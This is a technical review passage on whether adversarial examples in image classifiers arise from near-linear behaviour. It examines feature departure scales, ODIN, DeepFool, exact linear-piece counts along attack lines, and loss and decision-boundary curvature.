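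Attack gradients tend to align with the singular directions that have the largest singular values. The gradient of any score computed from the features is Jᵀa, where J is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input and a lists the derivatives of the score with respect to the features. Jᵀa is a sum of the singular directions, each weighted by its singular value, so those with the largest values tend to dominate. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that perturbations from a ten-step attack aligned strongly with the leading singular directions of every trained network they tested.

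The first-order prediction fails at smaller perturbations along these directions. In every encoder, at least 90% of images had a departure scale below 0.1 gray levels along the top-ranked direction. In four of the seven encoders, the median departure scale was at or below the smallest distance measured, so its exact value is unknown.

From the start, the features here moved less than predicted. At 1.17 gray levels, the measured distance closest to one gray level, the median squared movement ranged from 0.06% of the predicted value for CLIP to 3.2% for DINOv2. Extrapolating from the gradient would therefore overestimate the length of the movement about fortyfold in CLIP and more than fivefold in DINOv2, where it was about 18% of the prediction. These directions can still be much more damaging than noise, because the movement predicted along them is at least 130 times that predicted for a random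 step, and 18% of that is still about 23 times the random-step prediction.

The leading singular direction maximizes the movement of the whole feature vector, whereas an attack needs only to change the difference between two logits. Much of the missing or misdirected movement could be irrelevant to that difference. Szymkowiak and colleagues therefore also tested the steps that two published methods take, using ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S/16 and two versions of ResNet-50, each with its final classification layer.

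### ODIN

ODIN is a method for detecting images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, start from the classifier's highest softmax probability, S, computed after dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature. Before scoring an image, they change it to

x + ε · sign(∇ log S)

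This is an FGSM step in reverse, since it raises the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. It tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate. In one test on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues chose ε by trying 21 values from zero to about one gray level on held-out images and keeping the one with the fewest such errors, so the procedure doesn't check whether the step is short enough for a linear approximation.

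With a common ImageNet setting of 0.357 gray levels, the step was longer than the departure scale along its own direction for every image in both ResNets, and for at least 93% of images in the other two models. The score changed in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size, depending on the model and the image set.

At the temperature used, 1,000, the softmax is so flat that log S is almost exactly a constant plus (z_max − z̄)/1000, where z_max is the highest logit and z̄ is the average logit. The final layer computes the logits as a linear function of the features, so the shortfall comes from the encoder, unlike the error that the curved cross-entropy loss can add even when the model is perfectly linear. The shortfall therefore directly measures how poorly the gradient predicted z_max − z̄, although along a path that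 leads away from misclassification.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is a true attack, and its first step is a strict test of linearity. It looks for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the label. For a two-class linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the label, the shortest route to the boundary is

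−f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

A step of this length changes the score by exactly −f(x), bringing it to zero. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current point, takes the step, computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it steps toward the class that appears nearest by the ratio MALT uses, but it recomputes that ratio at every step. Because the iterations can stop exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the perturbation by 2% to move the image across it.

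If the network were linear, the first step would change every label. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that it changed the label of 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the model. The score difference still changed by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount.

These figures are compatible because the step leaves almost no margin for error. Suppose the predicted class leads by 5 logits. With the extra 2%, DeepFool takes a step that should reduce the lead by 5.1, so the label changes only if the actual reduction is at least 98% of the predicted one. At 94% the lead shrinks by 4.8 to 0.2, and at 66% it shrinks by 3.4 to 1.6.

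The first step had a median length of only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, but the median departure scale along it was at most 0.04. The step was longer than the departure scale in 77% to 90% of images. These longer steps changed the label 0.2% to 6.0% of the time for three of the models and 25.5% of the time for ConvNeXt-T. Steps within the departure scale changed the label 57% to 90% of the time. They could still fail because the tolerance allows the step to be about 5% too short, which is more than the 2% margin.

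DeepFool compensates by taking more steps. The median number of iterations was one when the first step was within the departure scale, two when it was up to three times that scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times that scale. The final perturbation's length was typically within 0.6% of the minimum needed to change the label in that direction.

The 2014 hypothesis looks better on this test than on the others. The relevant distance is that to the nearest adversarial example, which DeepFool's first steps suggest is often well under one gray level for these ordinarily trained classifiers. Over most of that distance, the gradient at the original image predicted the change in the score to within about a third. This rough linearity is enough to find the direction of the boundary but not its location.

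### Why attacks succeed outside the linear regime

A fixed-budget attack can tolerate much larger errors in the first-order prediction than DeepFool's first step can. It succeeds if the wrong class comes out ahead by any amount, and it usually moves the image much farther than necessary. A budget of 4 gray levels allows a perturbation roughly 30 to 70 times as long as DeepFool's median first step. If the score kept changing at its initial rate over that distance, the total change would be about 30 times the correct class's lead, so an attack could succeed even if only about 3% of the predicted change occurred. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because FGSM moves along the sign of the gradient, not in DeepFool's direction, but the margin is large enough to allow for severe prediction errors.

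An iterative attack relies even less on the initial gradient, because it computes a new one after every step. The sideways movement that lowers the mean cosine may not hinder either kind of attack, since it doesn't necessarily change the difference between two logits.

Short departure scales are therefore poor evidence that gradient attacks will fail. The measurements in the table also have limited application to attacks, because Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the response along random and leading singular directions, which are not attack directions, and not along a complete FGSM or PGD perturbation at a standard budget. They also let perturbed pixel values go below black or above white, which real attacks don't allow. This would matter little at the small departure scales along random directions, but they did not check its effect at larger distances.

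### Effects of training

Measurements on untrained networks partly support Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are nearly linear by design. With random initial weights, the median departure scale along random directions was 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 for ViT-S/16, both above the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4, but only 0.26 for ResNet-50.

Training removed most of this linearity. The departure scales of the three architectures differed by a factor of about 50 before training but only 1.3 afterwards, when they ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. In a ConvNeXt-T that Szymkowiak and colleagues trained themselves, the median departure scale was still 16.2 gray levels about a third of the way through the first pass over the training images, but fell to 1.4 by the end of that pass and 0.17 after 128 passes. Training also reduced the differences between smaller residual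 networks on CIFAR-10, where the departure scale was inversely proportional to depth at initialization but nearly the same for networks of 8 and 218 layers after training.

The departure scale also depends on what the network learns. An 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, had a median departure scale 2.5 times as large as when it was trained with true labels. In a version that used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, it was 3.2 times as large. Shuffling the labels also eliminated the stretch in which features move farther than predicted, which had occurred for 85% of test images in the ReLU network trained with true labels. Training a nonlinear network on photographs is therefore not enough to produce this stretch.

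All three supervised ImageNet encoders kept this behaviour after fine-tuning on 1,000 images with shuffled labels. The median departure scale stayed at 0.15 for ResNet-50 but rose from 0.12 to 0.23 for ConvNeXt-T and from 0.16 to 0.78 for ViT-S/16.

Adversarial training with Euclidean budgets shrank ResNet-50's predicted squared movement about 1,700-fold but barely changed its departure scale. The peak size ratio rose from 2.6 without adversarial training to 658 at the largest budget, mostly because the predicted squared movement in its denominator had become so small, rather than because nonlinearity had surged. Dividing 658 by 1,700 gives about 0.4, so even at its peak, the robust network's squared movement per unit of distance was roughly 40% of what the Jacobian predicted for a much less robust one.

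Max-norm budgets had a different effect on the linear range. For ResNet-50, the median rose from 0.23 gray levels without adversarial training to between 0.38 and 0.46 at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 gray levels, then fell to 0.09 at a budget of 8. A budget of 4 raised ConvNeXt-T's median from 0.13 to 0.42 and ViT-S/16's from 0.23 to 0.77. Adversarial training can extend the linear range two- or threefold, but the range remained much shorter than the budget in every case. Melamed and colleagues found that logits stayed nearly linear over several gray levels in models trained this way, which suggests that logits may follow their first-order predictions to much larger perturbations than features do.

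### Earlier measurements of features

Roth and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial training. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured the Taylor error of its penultimate features, which is the distance between the actual features and the Jacobian's prediction, at increasing distances along random and adversarial directions. The adversarially trained network was "significantly more linear" than the ordinary one, and they judged the Jacobian a good approximation throughout the training budget, a Euclidean length of 1.75, or about 8 gray levels per pixel if spread evenly over the image.

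Their error is absolute, so it also shrinks when the features respond less to the perturbation. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values, and they describe the resulting models as remaining "flat" even in the adversarial direction. A smaller response could account for much of the improvement without any change in the departure scale, though the two studies also differ in network, dataset and attack direction. The absolute error is still the more useful number for judging how far the features can stray from the prediction, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the predicted movement occurs.

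Another of their measurements agrees better with the newer results. In every network, larger adversarial perturbations aligned less with the leading singular direction at the original image. They consider this unsurprising because the networks deviate more from linearity as the perturbation grows.

In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) moved ImageNet photographs along the FGSM direction in 50 equal steps, up to about 13 gray levels, and measured the angle between successive movements of the penultimate-layer features. In two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the features' direction of movement changed little from step to step. In two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, it changed sharply during the first few steps for some images and then became steadier.

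They concluded that convolutional networks respond "fairly" linearly near an image, whereas the newer measurements give ResNet-50 a departure scale of 0.15 gray levels. Both can be true because each of their steps was about 0.26 gray levels long, so the features could have departed from the Jacobian's prediction before the first step ended. Their angles are between consecutive steps, not between a step and the Jacobian's prediction, so a path that bends at once and then runs straight would look linear. Small turns also add up, and twelve successive turns of 5 degrees in the same plane total 60 degrees.

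ConvNeXt-Tiny uses convolutions instead of attention, but it behaved like the transformers, so the difference Kim and colleagues found does not separate convolutional networks from transformers in general. They traced the bending to particular components. Convolutions added none, while GELU units, which ConvNeXt shares with the transformers, added more than twice as much as ReLUs. Attention and layer normalization, which rescales the features within each layer, also contributed.

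Images whose features turned sharply at the first step were more likely to survive a ten-step attack with a budget of a quarter or half of a gray level. In these cases, nonlinearity close to the image made the network harder to fool, as the 2014 hypothesis would predict. However, Kim and colleagues argue that the curved path only hides a nearby decision boundary. When they added random noise to an image before computing the FGSM direction, Swin-T's features moved in a nearly straight line and crossed a boundary sooner. The noise had a root-mean-square size of about 13 gray levels, more than three times the usual ImageNet budget, so the experiment doesn't establish that a standard attack could find the same path.

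## Counting the exact linear pieces between an image and its adversarial example

Along any straight line through input space, the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, with pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off. Software can locate every such point, so linearity can be tested without choosing a tolerance. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, located these points on the lines from test images to their FGSM examples. They found many linear pieces along these lines and concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples is wrong.

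### How ExactLine finds the pieces

Their algorithm, ExactLine, starts with the first layer, where each unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs. As the input moves steadily from one end of a line to the other, the sum moves steadily from some value q to some value r. It can cross zero only once, at the fraction

α = q / (q − r)

of the way along. If α is not between 0 and 1, the unit never switches on this line.

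Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the rule with a two-unit network that turns a loan applicant's age and income, in thousands of dollars, into an approval score and a premium:

- score = ReLU(−1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)
- premium = ReLU(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

Suppose the applicant goes from age 20 and $30,000 to age 30 and $50,000. The sum inside the score unit rises from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The sum inside the premium unit falls from 4 to −2, so that unit switches off two thirds of the way. The line therefore has three pieces. Only the premium unit is on in the first, both units are on in the second, and only the score unit is on in the third.

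For a deeper network, ExactLine repeats the procedure layer by layer. The first layer maps each piece to a straight segment in its output space, and the second layer's units cut that segment by the same rule. With l layers of d units, the number of pieces could grow as fast as dˡ. In practice, most units never switch between on and off along a given line, and the algorithm takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Large ImageNet networks took over an hour because of their max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window.

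*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that neighbouring regions with different on-off patterns can compute the same linear function, for instance when a whole layer outputs zero. ExactLine could count two such regions as separate pieces, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on real networks it usually returns the smallest possible set of pieces.

### Attack lines and random lines

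Sotoudeh and Thakur divided the number of linear pieces on each line by the line's length to get a density. They compared two lines of equal length from the same image, one to an FGSM example that changed the label and one in a random direction. They did this for networks trained normally, with PGD, and with DiffAI, which trains on guaranteed bounds covering every perturbation within a budget. For one photograph of a bird, the density was 212.60 pieces per unit of length towards an FGSM example labelled "cat", and 129.46 in a random direction that left the label unchanged. If their unit is Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1, the line to the FGSM example crosses about 46 pieces for each gray level in the FGSM step size.

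The table gives the medians from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, with the 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets. The last column compares networks on the same FGSM line, so a value above 1 means the normally trained network has more pieces.

| Dataset | Training | FGSM density ÷ random density | Normal network's density ÷ this network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | – |
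| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) |

On CIFAR-10, attack lines crossed clearly more pieces than random lines under all three kinds of training. The result was weaker on MNIST, where about a quarter of the attack lines crossed no more pieces than their random counterparts even in the normally trained network. In the MNIST network trained with DiffAI, there was typically no difference between the two.

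Sotoudeh and Thakur also write that robustly trained networks have up to five times fewer pieces. That figure matches the upper end of the DiffAI range on CIFAR-10, whose median is 3.37. PGD training had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the PGD-trained network typically had about 14% more pieces than the normal one. The evidence linking fewer pieces to DiffAI is therefore stronger than the evidence linking them to robustness in general.

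Sotoudeh and Thakur read the higher density along attack lines as a sign that adversarial directions are unusually nonlinear, but we would expect some excess even in a network that is close to linear. A unit switches when its weighted sum reaches zero, which happens sooner in directions that change the sum quickly. An attack direction has to change hidden units quickly to change the logits, so it should also switch more of them over the same distance.

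The excess is also small compared with the difference in how much the score changes. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, and weights of equal magnitude, a worst-case step changes the score about 55 times as much as a typical random step. If a network responded in roughly the same way, an attack line with 1.78 times the density of pieces would cross about 1/31 as many pieces per unit of change in the score as a random line.

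### Region density near data and during training

The number of linear pieces on a line depends heavily on the network's size. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that at random initialization the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the segment's length. The theoretical maximum grows exponentially, but reaching it takes finely tuned weights, and adding a little noise to them brings the count back down. With random weights, a unit's weighted sum doesn't oscillate much along a line, so each unit adds only a few points where one piece meets the next.

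They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the exact number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image. At initialization the count was very close to the number of units. It dipped slightly early in training, rebounded, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value for 20 passes through the data.

The distance from a typical point to the nearest region boundary did the reverse, first growing and then shrinking. Throughout training it was roughly 0.4 to 1.5 divided by the number of units. For a network with 200 units, that is 0.002 to 0.0075, or about 0.02 to 0.07 gray levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The perturbations usually allowed on MNIST are about a thousand times larger, so even in a very small network, the perturbed image leaves its starting region almost at once.

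It is less clear how the linear regions near the training data change late in training. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) derives an upper bound on the number of regions inside a sphere around a data point. In its experiments, the number of training samples with only one region in their neighbourhood almost always grew until training converged, though it sometimes fell slightly just before. Hanin and Rolnick saw boundaries move back towards the data after the early phase, with similar results whether they measured from random points, training images or test images. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) also tracked how the boundaries near training data move during training.

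Zhang and Wu measured the width of a linear region by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. They compared regions containing MNIST test images, regions on the decision boundary between a test image and the average image of another class, and regions on the boundary between a test image and its PGD example. The regions on ordinary decision boundaries were usually narrower than those around test images. The regions on adversarial boundaries were closer in width to those around test images, so the network's regions don't appear to become unusually narrow where an attack succeeds.

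Training choices changed these widths even when they barely affected accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values during training, produced the narrowest regions. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the regions on ordinary decision boundaries.

A network can therefore cross more linear pieces along a path without being further from approximately linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the responses of trained residual networks with 8 and 218 layers depart from the first-order prediction by a given fraction at nearly the same scale. If the number of pieces grows with the number of units in those networks too, the 218-layer network crosses many more pieces before reaching that scale.

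### Whether the counts refute the linear explanation

Sotoudeh and Thakur started with a strict version of the 2014 hypothesis, in which an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region, and their counts refute it. Goodfellow and colleagues probably did not mean this version, since they described their own logit curves as piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the assumption is "stronger than necessary", because the argument holds as long as the gradient is reasonably constant along the line.

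How much the joins matter follows from the exact change in a network's output N along a line. Let v be the line's direction, scaled to length one, and let piece i have length ℓᵢ and gradient gᵢ. For a line of total length T,

N(x + Tv) − N(x) = ℓ₁(g₁·v) + ℓ₂(g₂·v) + …

The first-order prediction replaces every gradient in this sum with g₁. Its error depends only on the slopes gᵢ·v, and errors from pieces steeper than the first can cancel errors from shallower pieces.

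The cancellation occurs in the loan network. The score minus the premium starts at −4. Its slopes on the three pieces are 6, 9 and 3 per full length of the line, and each piece covers a third of the line. The average slope is 6, the same as the starting slope, so the first-order prediction for the far end, −4 + 6 = 2, is exactly right despite the two joins. Two thirds of the way along, however, the prediction is 0 and the true value is 1.

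The same thing can happen in a deep network. A ReLU's output bends upwards whether the unit is switching on or off, so each switch increases a logit's slope if the unit pushes that logit up and decreases it if the unit pushes the logit down. Hundreds of switches of both kinds can leave the average slope almost unchanged, but the logit will curve if one kind outweighs the other.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's better evidence comes from comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient on each later piece. They averaged the differences, giving longer pieces more weight. Over all the images they tested, the average difference exceeded 250%, and they concluded that the relaxed version of the hypothesis fails as well.

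That figure is hard to interpret because it is a single average, with no formula, median or breakdown by dataset and training method. A relative error becomes very large when the starting gradient is close to zero, so a few images could dominate the average. If the gradient changed by 50% for 95 images out of 100 and by 4,050% for the other five, the average would be 250%.

A figure of 250% would be a serious problem for the hypothesis if it described the gradients of the logits, but only weak evidence against it if it described the gradient of the loss. The paper describes the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the loss gradient. In the earlier example of a perfectly linear two-class model whose lead falls from 5 to −0.9, the loss gradient differs from its starting value by about 3,000% on average along the way, even though the logits have no joins.

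Even for logits, the figure would include gradient changes perpendicular to the path, which don't affect the slope along it. The same is true of Melamed and colleagues' α. A 250% change in a random direction among CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions would typically alter the slope along the starting gradient by only about 5%.

A real network's gradient does not change randomly in this way. A unit can switch only if its weighted sum changes along the line, so each switch generally alters the slope along the line. Zhang and Wu found that neighbouring regions have similar gradients, although batch normalization made them slightly less similar. This suggests that each change in slope is small, but it doesn't limit how large the changes can be when added together.

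Another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments shows how little a raw count of pieces reveals. It used integrated gradients, a method that attributes a classifier's output to individual pixels by averaging the gradient along a line, here from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The line crossed an average of 2,583 pieces in the smallest of three networks and 14,065 in the largest. Yet 137 to 269 evenly spaced gradients were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact result, or one gradient for every 19 to 52 pieces. A few hundred gradients can therefore capture the combined effect of thousands of joins. This doesn't make the network linear along the line, since evenly spaced samples can also average out a gradient that fluctuates widely.

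Testing the relaxed hypothesis requires the slope along the path, which ExactLine could supply by multiplying each piece's gradient by the step direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the equivalent slope for features, the Jacobian multiplied by the direction of movement, at points along random lines. They compared it with its starting value using a normalized product that equals 1 if the slope hasn't changed. In the three supervised ImageNet encoders, the normalized product fell below 0.5 within about 0.3 gray levels of the start, so the slope of their features changes quickly along random lines.

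The difference between two logits kept more of its initial slope along an attack. Over DeepFool's first step, the median image's average slope was 66% to 94% of its starting value, depending on the model. However, that step covers only a small fraction of the usual ImageNet perturbation budget.

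## Curvature of the loss and of the decision boundary

Curvature describes how the gradient changes in every direction around an image, while an exact count of linear pieces covers only one line at a time. Researchers usually measure curvature with the input Hessian H from the Taylor expansion. Each entry of H is the rate at which one component of the loss gradient changes with one pixel value.

The Hessian H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue. If an image moves a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the slope in that direction changes by λt and the second-order term adds ½λt² to the loss. Suppose the loss initially rises by 2 per unit of distance in a direction where λ = 10. At a distance of 0.1, the first-order term adds 0.2 to the loss and the second-order term adds 0.05. At 0.4, each adds 0.8.

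### Estimating curvature over a finite step

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, H has about 9.4 million entries. For an ImageNet photograph it has about 22.7 billion. Researchers avoid computing the whole matrix by multiplying it by one direction z at a time, which takes only two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

Power iteration uses such products to find the eigenvalue of H that is largest in absolute value. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one and repeats until the direction settles.

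As the step h shrinks to zero, the formula's result approaches the exact second derivative at the image. In a ReLU network, the second derivative of the logits is zero wherever it exists, so this limit misses every bend in them. Suppose a logit has a slope of 1 up to a distance of 0.01 from the image and a slope of 2 beyond it. The estimated curvature is 0 with h = 0.001, 50 with h = 0.02 and 2 with h = 0.5. Each estimate is correct for its step, so an eigenvalue estimated this way is hard to interpret without knowing h.

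Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used a finite step to measure how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood relevant to attacks, because the exact second derivative can reflect variations too local to matter.

### Curvature from the softmax

The exact Hessian of a ReLU network's loss is not zero, because the cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the logits. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived a formula for it:

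H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

Each column of W is the gradient of one logit, p is the vector of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. The logits contribute only their gradients, so all the curvature comes from the softmax.

With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) wwᵀ, where p is now the correct class's probability and w is the gradient of its lead over the other class. The only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖², and its eigenvector is parallel to the loss gradient. As the correct class's lead shrinks from 5 to 0, p(1 − p) grows about 38-fold, from 0.0066 to 0.25. The loss therefore curves most sharply at the decision boundary, even if the logits are exactly linear.

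*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proved that, at almost every input, the input Hessian of a ReLU network's loss has no negative eigenvalues and a rank no greater than the number of classes. At most ten of the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image can therefore be nonzero. Within one linear region, a linear estimate from the gradient also never exceeds the actual change in loss. This guarantee doesn't hold across region boundaries, because a logit can bend up or down where a ReLU switches on or off.

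Singla and colleagues proved that when there are many classes and the network is confident, one eigenvalue of the loss Hessian dominates and its eigenvector is almost parallel to the gradient. Under those conditions, the second-order term changes the predicted rise in loss but hardly changes which direction raises the loss most. They checked this with ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images by computing maps of the most influential pixels with and without the Hessian. The maps were nearly the same for confident predictions but differed for uncertain ones.

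Yao and colleagues also built attacks that adjust the gradient using the Hessian, but these were weaker than attacks using the plain gradient. On MNIST, FGSM cut a normally trained network's accuracy to 60.4%, while the second-order version left it at 82.0%. For Euclidean attacks, the accuracies were 14.3% and 33.2%. A likely reason is that the adjustment, a Newton step, divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, which shortens the step along the most curved directions. Those directions tend to be close to the gradient.

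### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated curvature for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They computed all 3,072 eigenvalues for each of 100 random test images, sorted them, and averaged them across images. They then fine-tuned each network on adversarial examples from DeepFool, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, and measured the curvature again. Starting from a trained network helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other effects of training.

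Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues were large in the ordinary networks, and that fine-tuning greatly reduced them. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the decision boundaries also became flatter and moved farther from the images.

We can infer little about the logits from the small number of large eigenvalues, since the softmax alone would limit a ten-class ReLU network to ten. Over a finite step, ReLU units that switch on or off can also add curvature. However, the paper doesn't state the value of h used to compute these profiles, so it is hard to separate the two contributions or to tell over what distance the loss became more linear.

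The direction of the curvature is more informative. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 (equivalent to about 65 degrees) before fine-tuning and 0.90 (about 26 degrees) afterwards. For two random directions it would be about 0.02.

We would expect this change if fine-tuning made the logits more linear. When the logits are linear over the step and only one rival class matters, the loss curves only because of the softmax, and only along the gradient. Curvature in the logits can lie in other directions. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured only the loss, so this explanation remains an inference.

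### Curvature and the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also calculated how curvature affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They consider a two-class model and assume that the loss near the image is exactly quadratic. The label changes when the loss reaches log 2, its value at a tie. Let c be the rise needed to get there, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed not to be negative, and α the length of the smallest perturbation δ that achieves it. Then

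c ≤ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ ≤ ‖g‖α + ½να²

The second inequality holds because a perturbation of length α gains at most ‖g‖α from the slope and at most ½να² from the curvature. Solving for α gives the lower bound:

α ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

If the gradient's length and the required rise are both 1, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature ν goes to zero. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24.

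Moving along the most curved direction gives an upper bound on the fooling distance. It has the same form as the lower bound, but with ‖g‖ replaced by the gradient's component in that direction. At ν = 4, the upper bound is 0.61 if the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction is 0.43, and 0.52 if the cosine is 0.90. If the quadratic assumption holds, both values are close enough to the lower bound to determine the fooling distance fairly well.

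Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that linearity is good for robustness, contrary to the 2014 hypothesis, but the two claims compare linear functions with different alternatives. For a given starting slope, a loss that curves upward reaches the threshold sooner than a straight one, and a loss that levels off reaches it later or never. The bound from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concerns losses that curve upward. Goodfellow and colleagues had functions that level off in mind when they contrasted linear models with radial basis function networks, whose response weakens with distance from stored points.

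The quadratic assumption ignores changes in curvature between the image and the boundary, and these can be large even in a very simple model. For example, if a two-class model has exactly linear logits and the correct class's lead of 5 shrinks by 1 per unit of distance, the boundary is 5 units away. A linear extrapolation of the loss from the image puts it 103 units away. Including the exact second derivative reduces the estimate to 13.4, still 2.7 times the true distance. The intended lower bound is too high because the softmax loss's curvature grows about 38-fold on the way to the boundary. The theorem is correct for a quadratic loss but guarantees nothing about a real network.

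Large networks can also have similar loss gradients and curvature at an image but differ away from it. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compares two ImageNet Swin transformers, one trained adversarially and the other with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. At unperturbed images, both had an average gradient length of 0.31, and their largest Hessian eigenvalues averaged 0.75 and 0.79. Yet under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4 gray levels, the adversarially trained model was 56.2% accurate and the other 51.6%. Along the path of a five-step attack, the gradient and the curvature grew more in the less robust model.

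### Curvature of the decision boundary

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured how it bends near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. For each image they found the closest point on the boundary. Let F be the difference between the two logits and H_F its Hessian. The gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary, and in any direction v of length one along the boundary, the curvature is

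κ = vᵀH_F v / ‖∇F‖

The boundary bends in that direction like a circle of radius 1/|κ|. κ does not depend on the softmax, and multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged. For a ReLU network, κ is zero within each linear region, so the boundary can bend only where regions meet.

The decision boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in only a few. Most of the curved directions had negative curvature. Fawzi and colleagues saw the same imbalance on ImageNet and used it to tell original images from copies with small adversarial perturbations.

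Different images shared many of the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions these images had most in common. The boundary also curved strongly along the leading shared directions near images outside the original 100.

Networks were also unusually sensitive along these 200 directions. In LeNet, random noise confined to them changed many more labels than noise of the same size perpendicular to them. The component of an adversarial perturbation within these directions had, on average, 0.64 of the perturbation's total length in LeNet and 0.60 in NiN, compared with 0.25 for random noise and about 0.1 for the difference between two natural images. The 200 directions make up 6.5% of the input dimensions but contained about 40% of the adversarial perturbation's squared length.

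Fawzi and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable in the directions where their decision boundaries curve, but the curvature doesn't necessarily cause the vulnerability. An image's smallest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where the two meet, so it is also perpendicular to the directions in which the boundary curves at that point. The overlap between vulnerable and curved directions must therefore come from directions in which the boundary curves near other images.

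Both findings could have the same cause. A network's logits can have slope or curvature only along input directions that affect them, so if the network responds strongly to only a few hundred directions, both slope and curvature will be concentrated in those directions.

As with the label maps, a flat boundary doesn't show that the logits are linear. It doesn't show that the loss is linear either, because the loss tends to curve most in a direction near its gradient, which the boundary measurement excludes. For example, the loss of a linear two-class model curves in one direction even though the boundary is flat.

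### Flat regions where the network is wrong

A flat loss around an image gives only limited protection. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied this using the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights of the final layer instead of the pixels. For one image, their measure of sharpness is

‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where w contains the final layer's weights, φ is the feature vector, and the sum runs over the class probabilities. The last factor again comes from the softmax, and it is small whenever the network is confident.

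They proved that low sharpness limits how much the loss can rise near an image, assuming the features change at a bounded rate. But even as the sharpness goes to zero, the proof guarantees a small rise only within a finite distance of the image, because higher-order terms remain.

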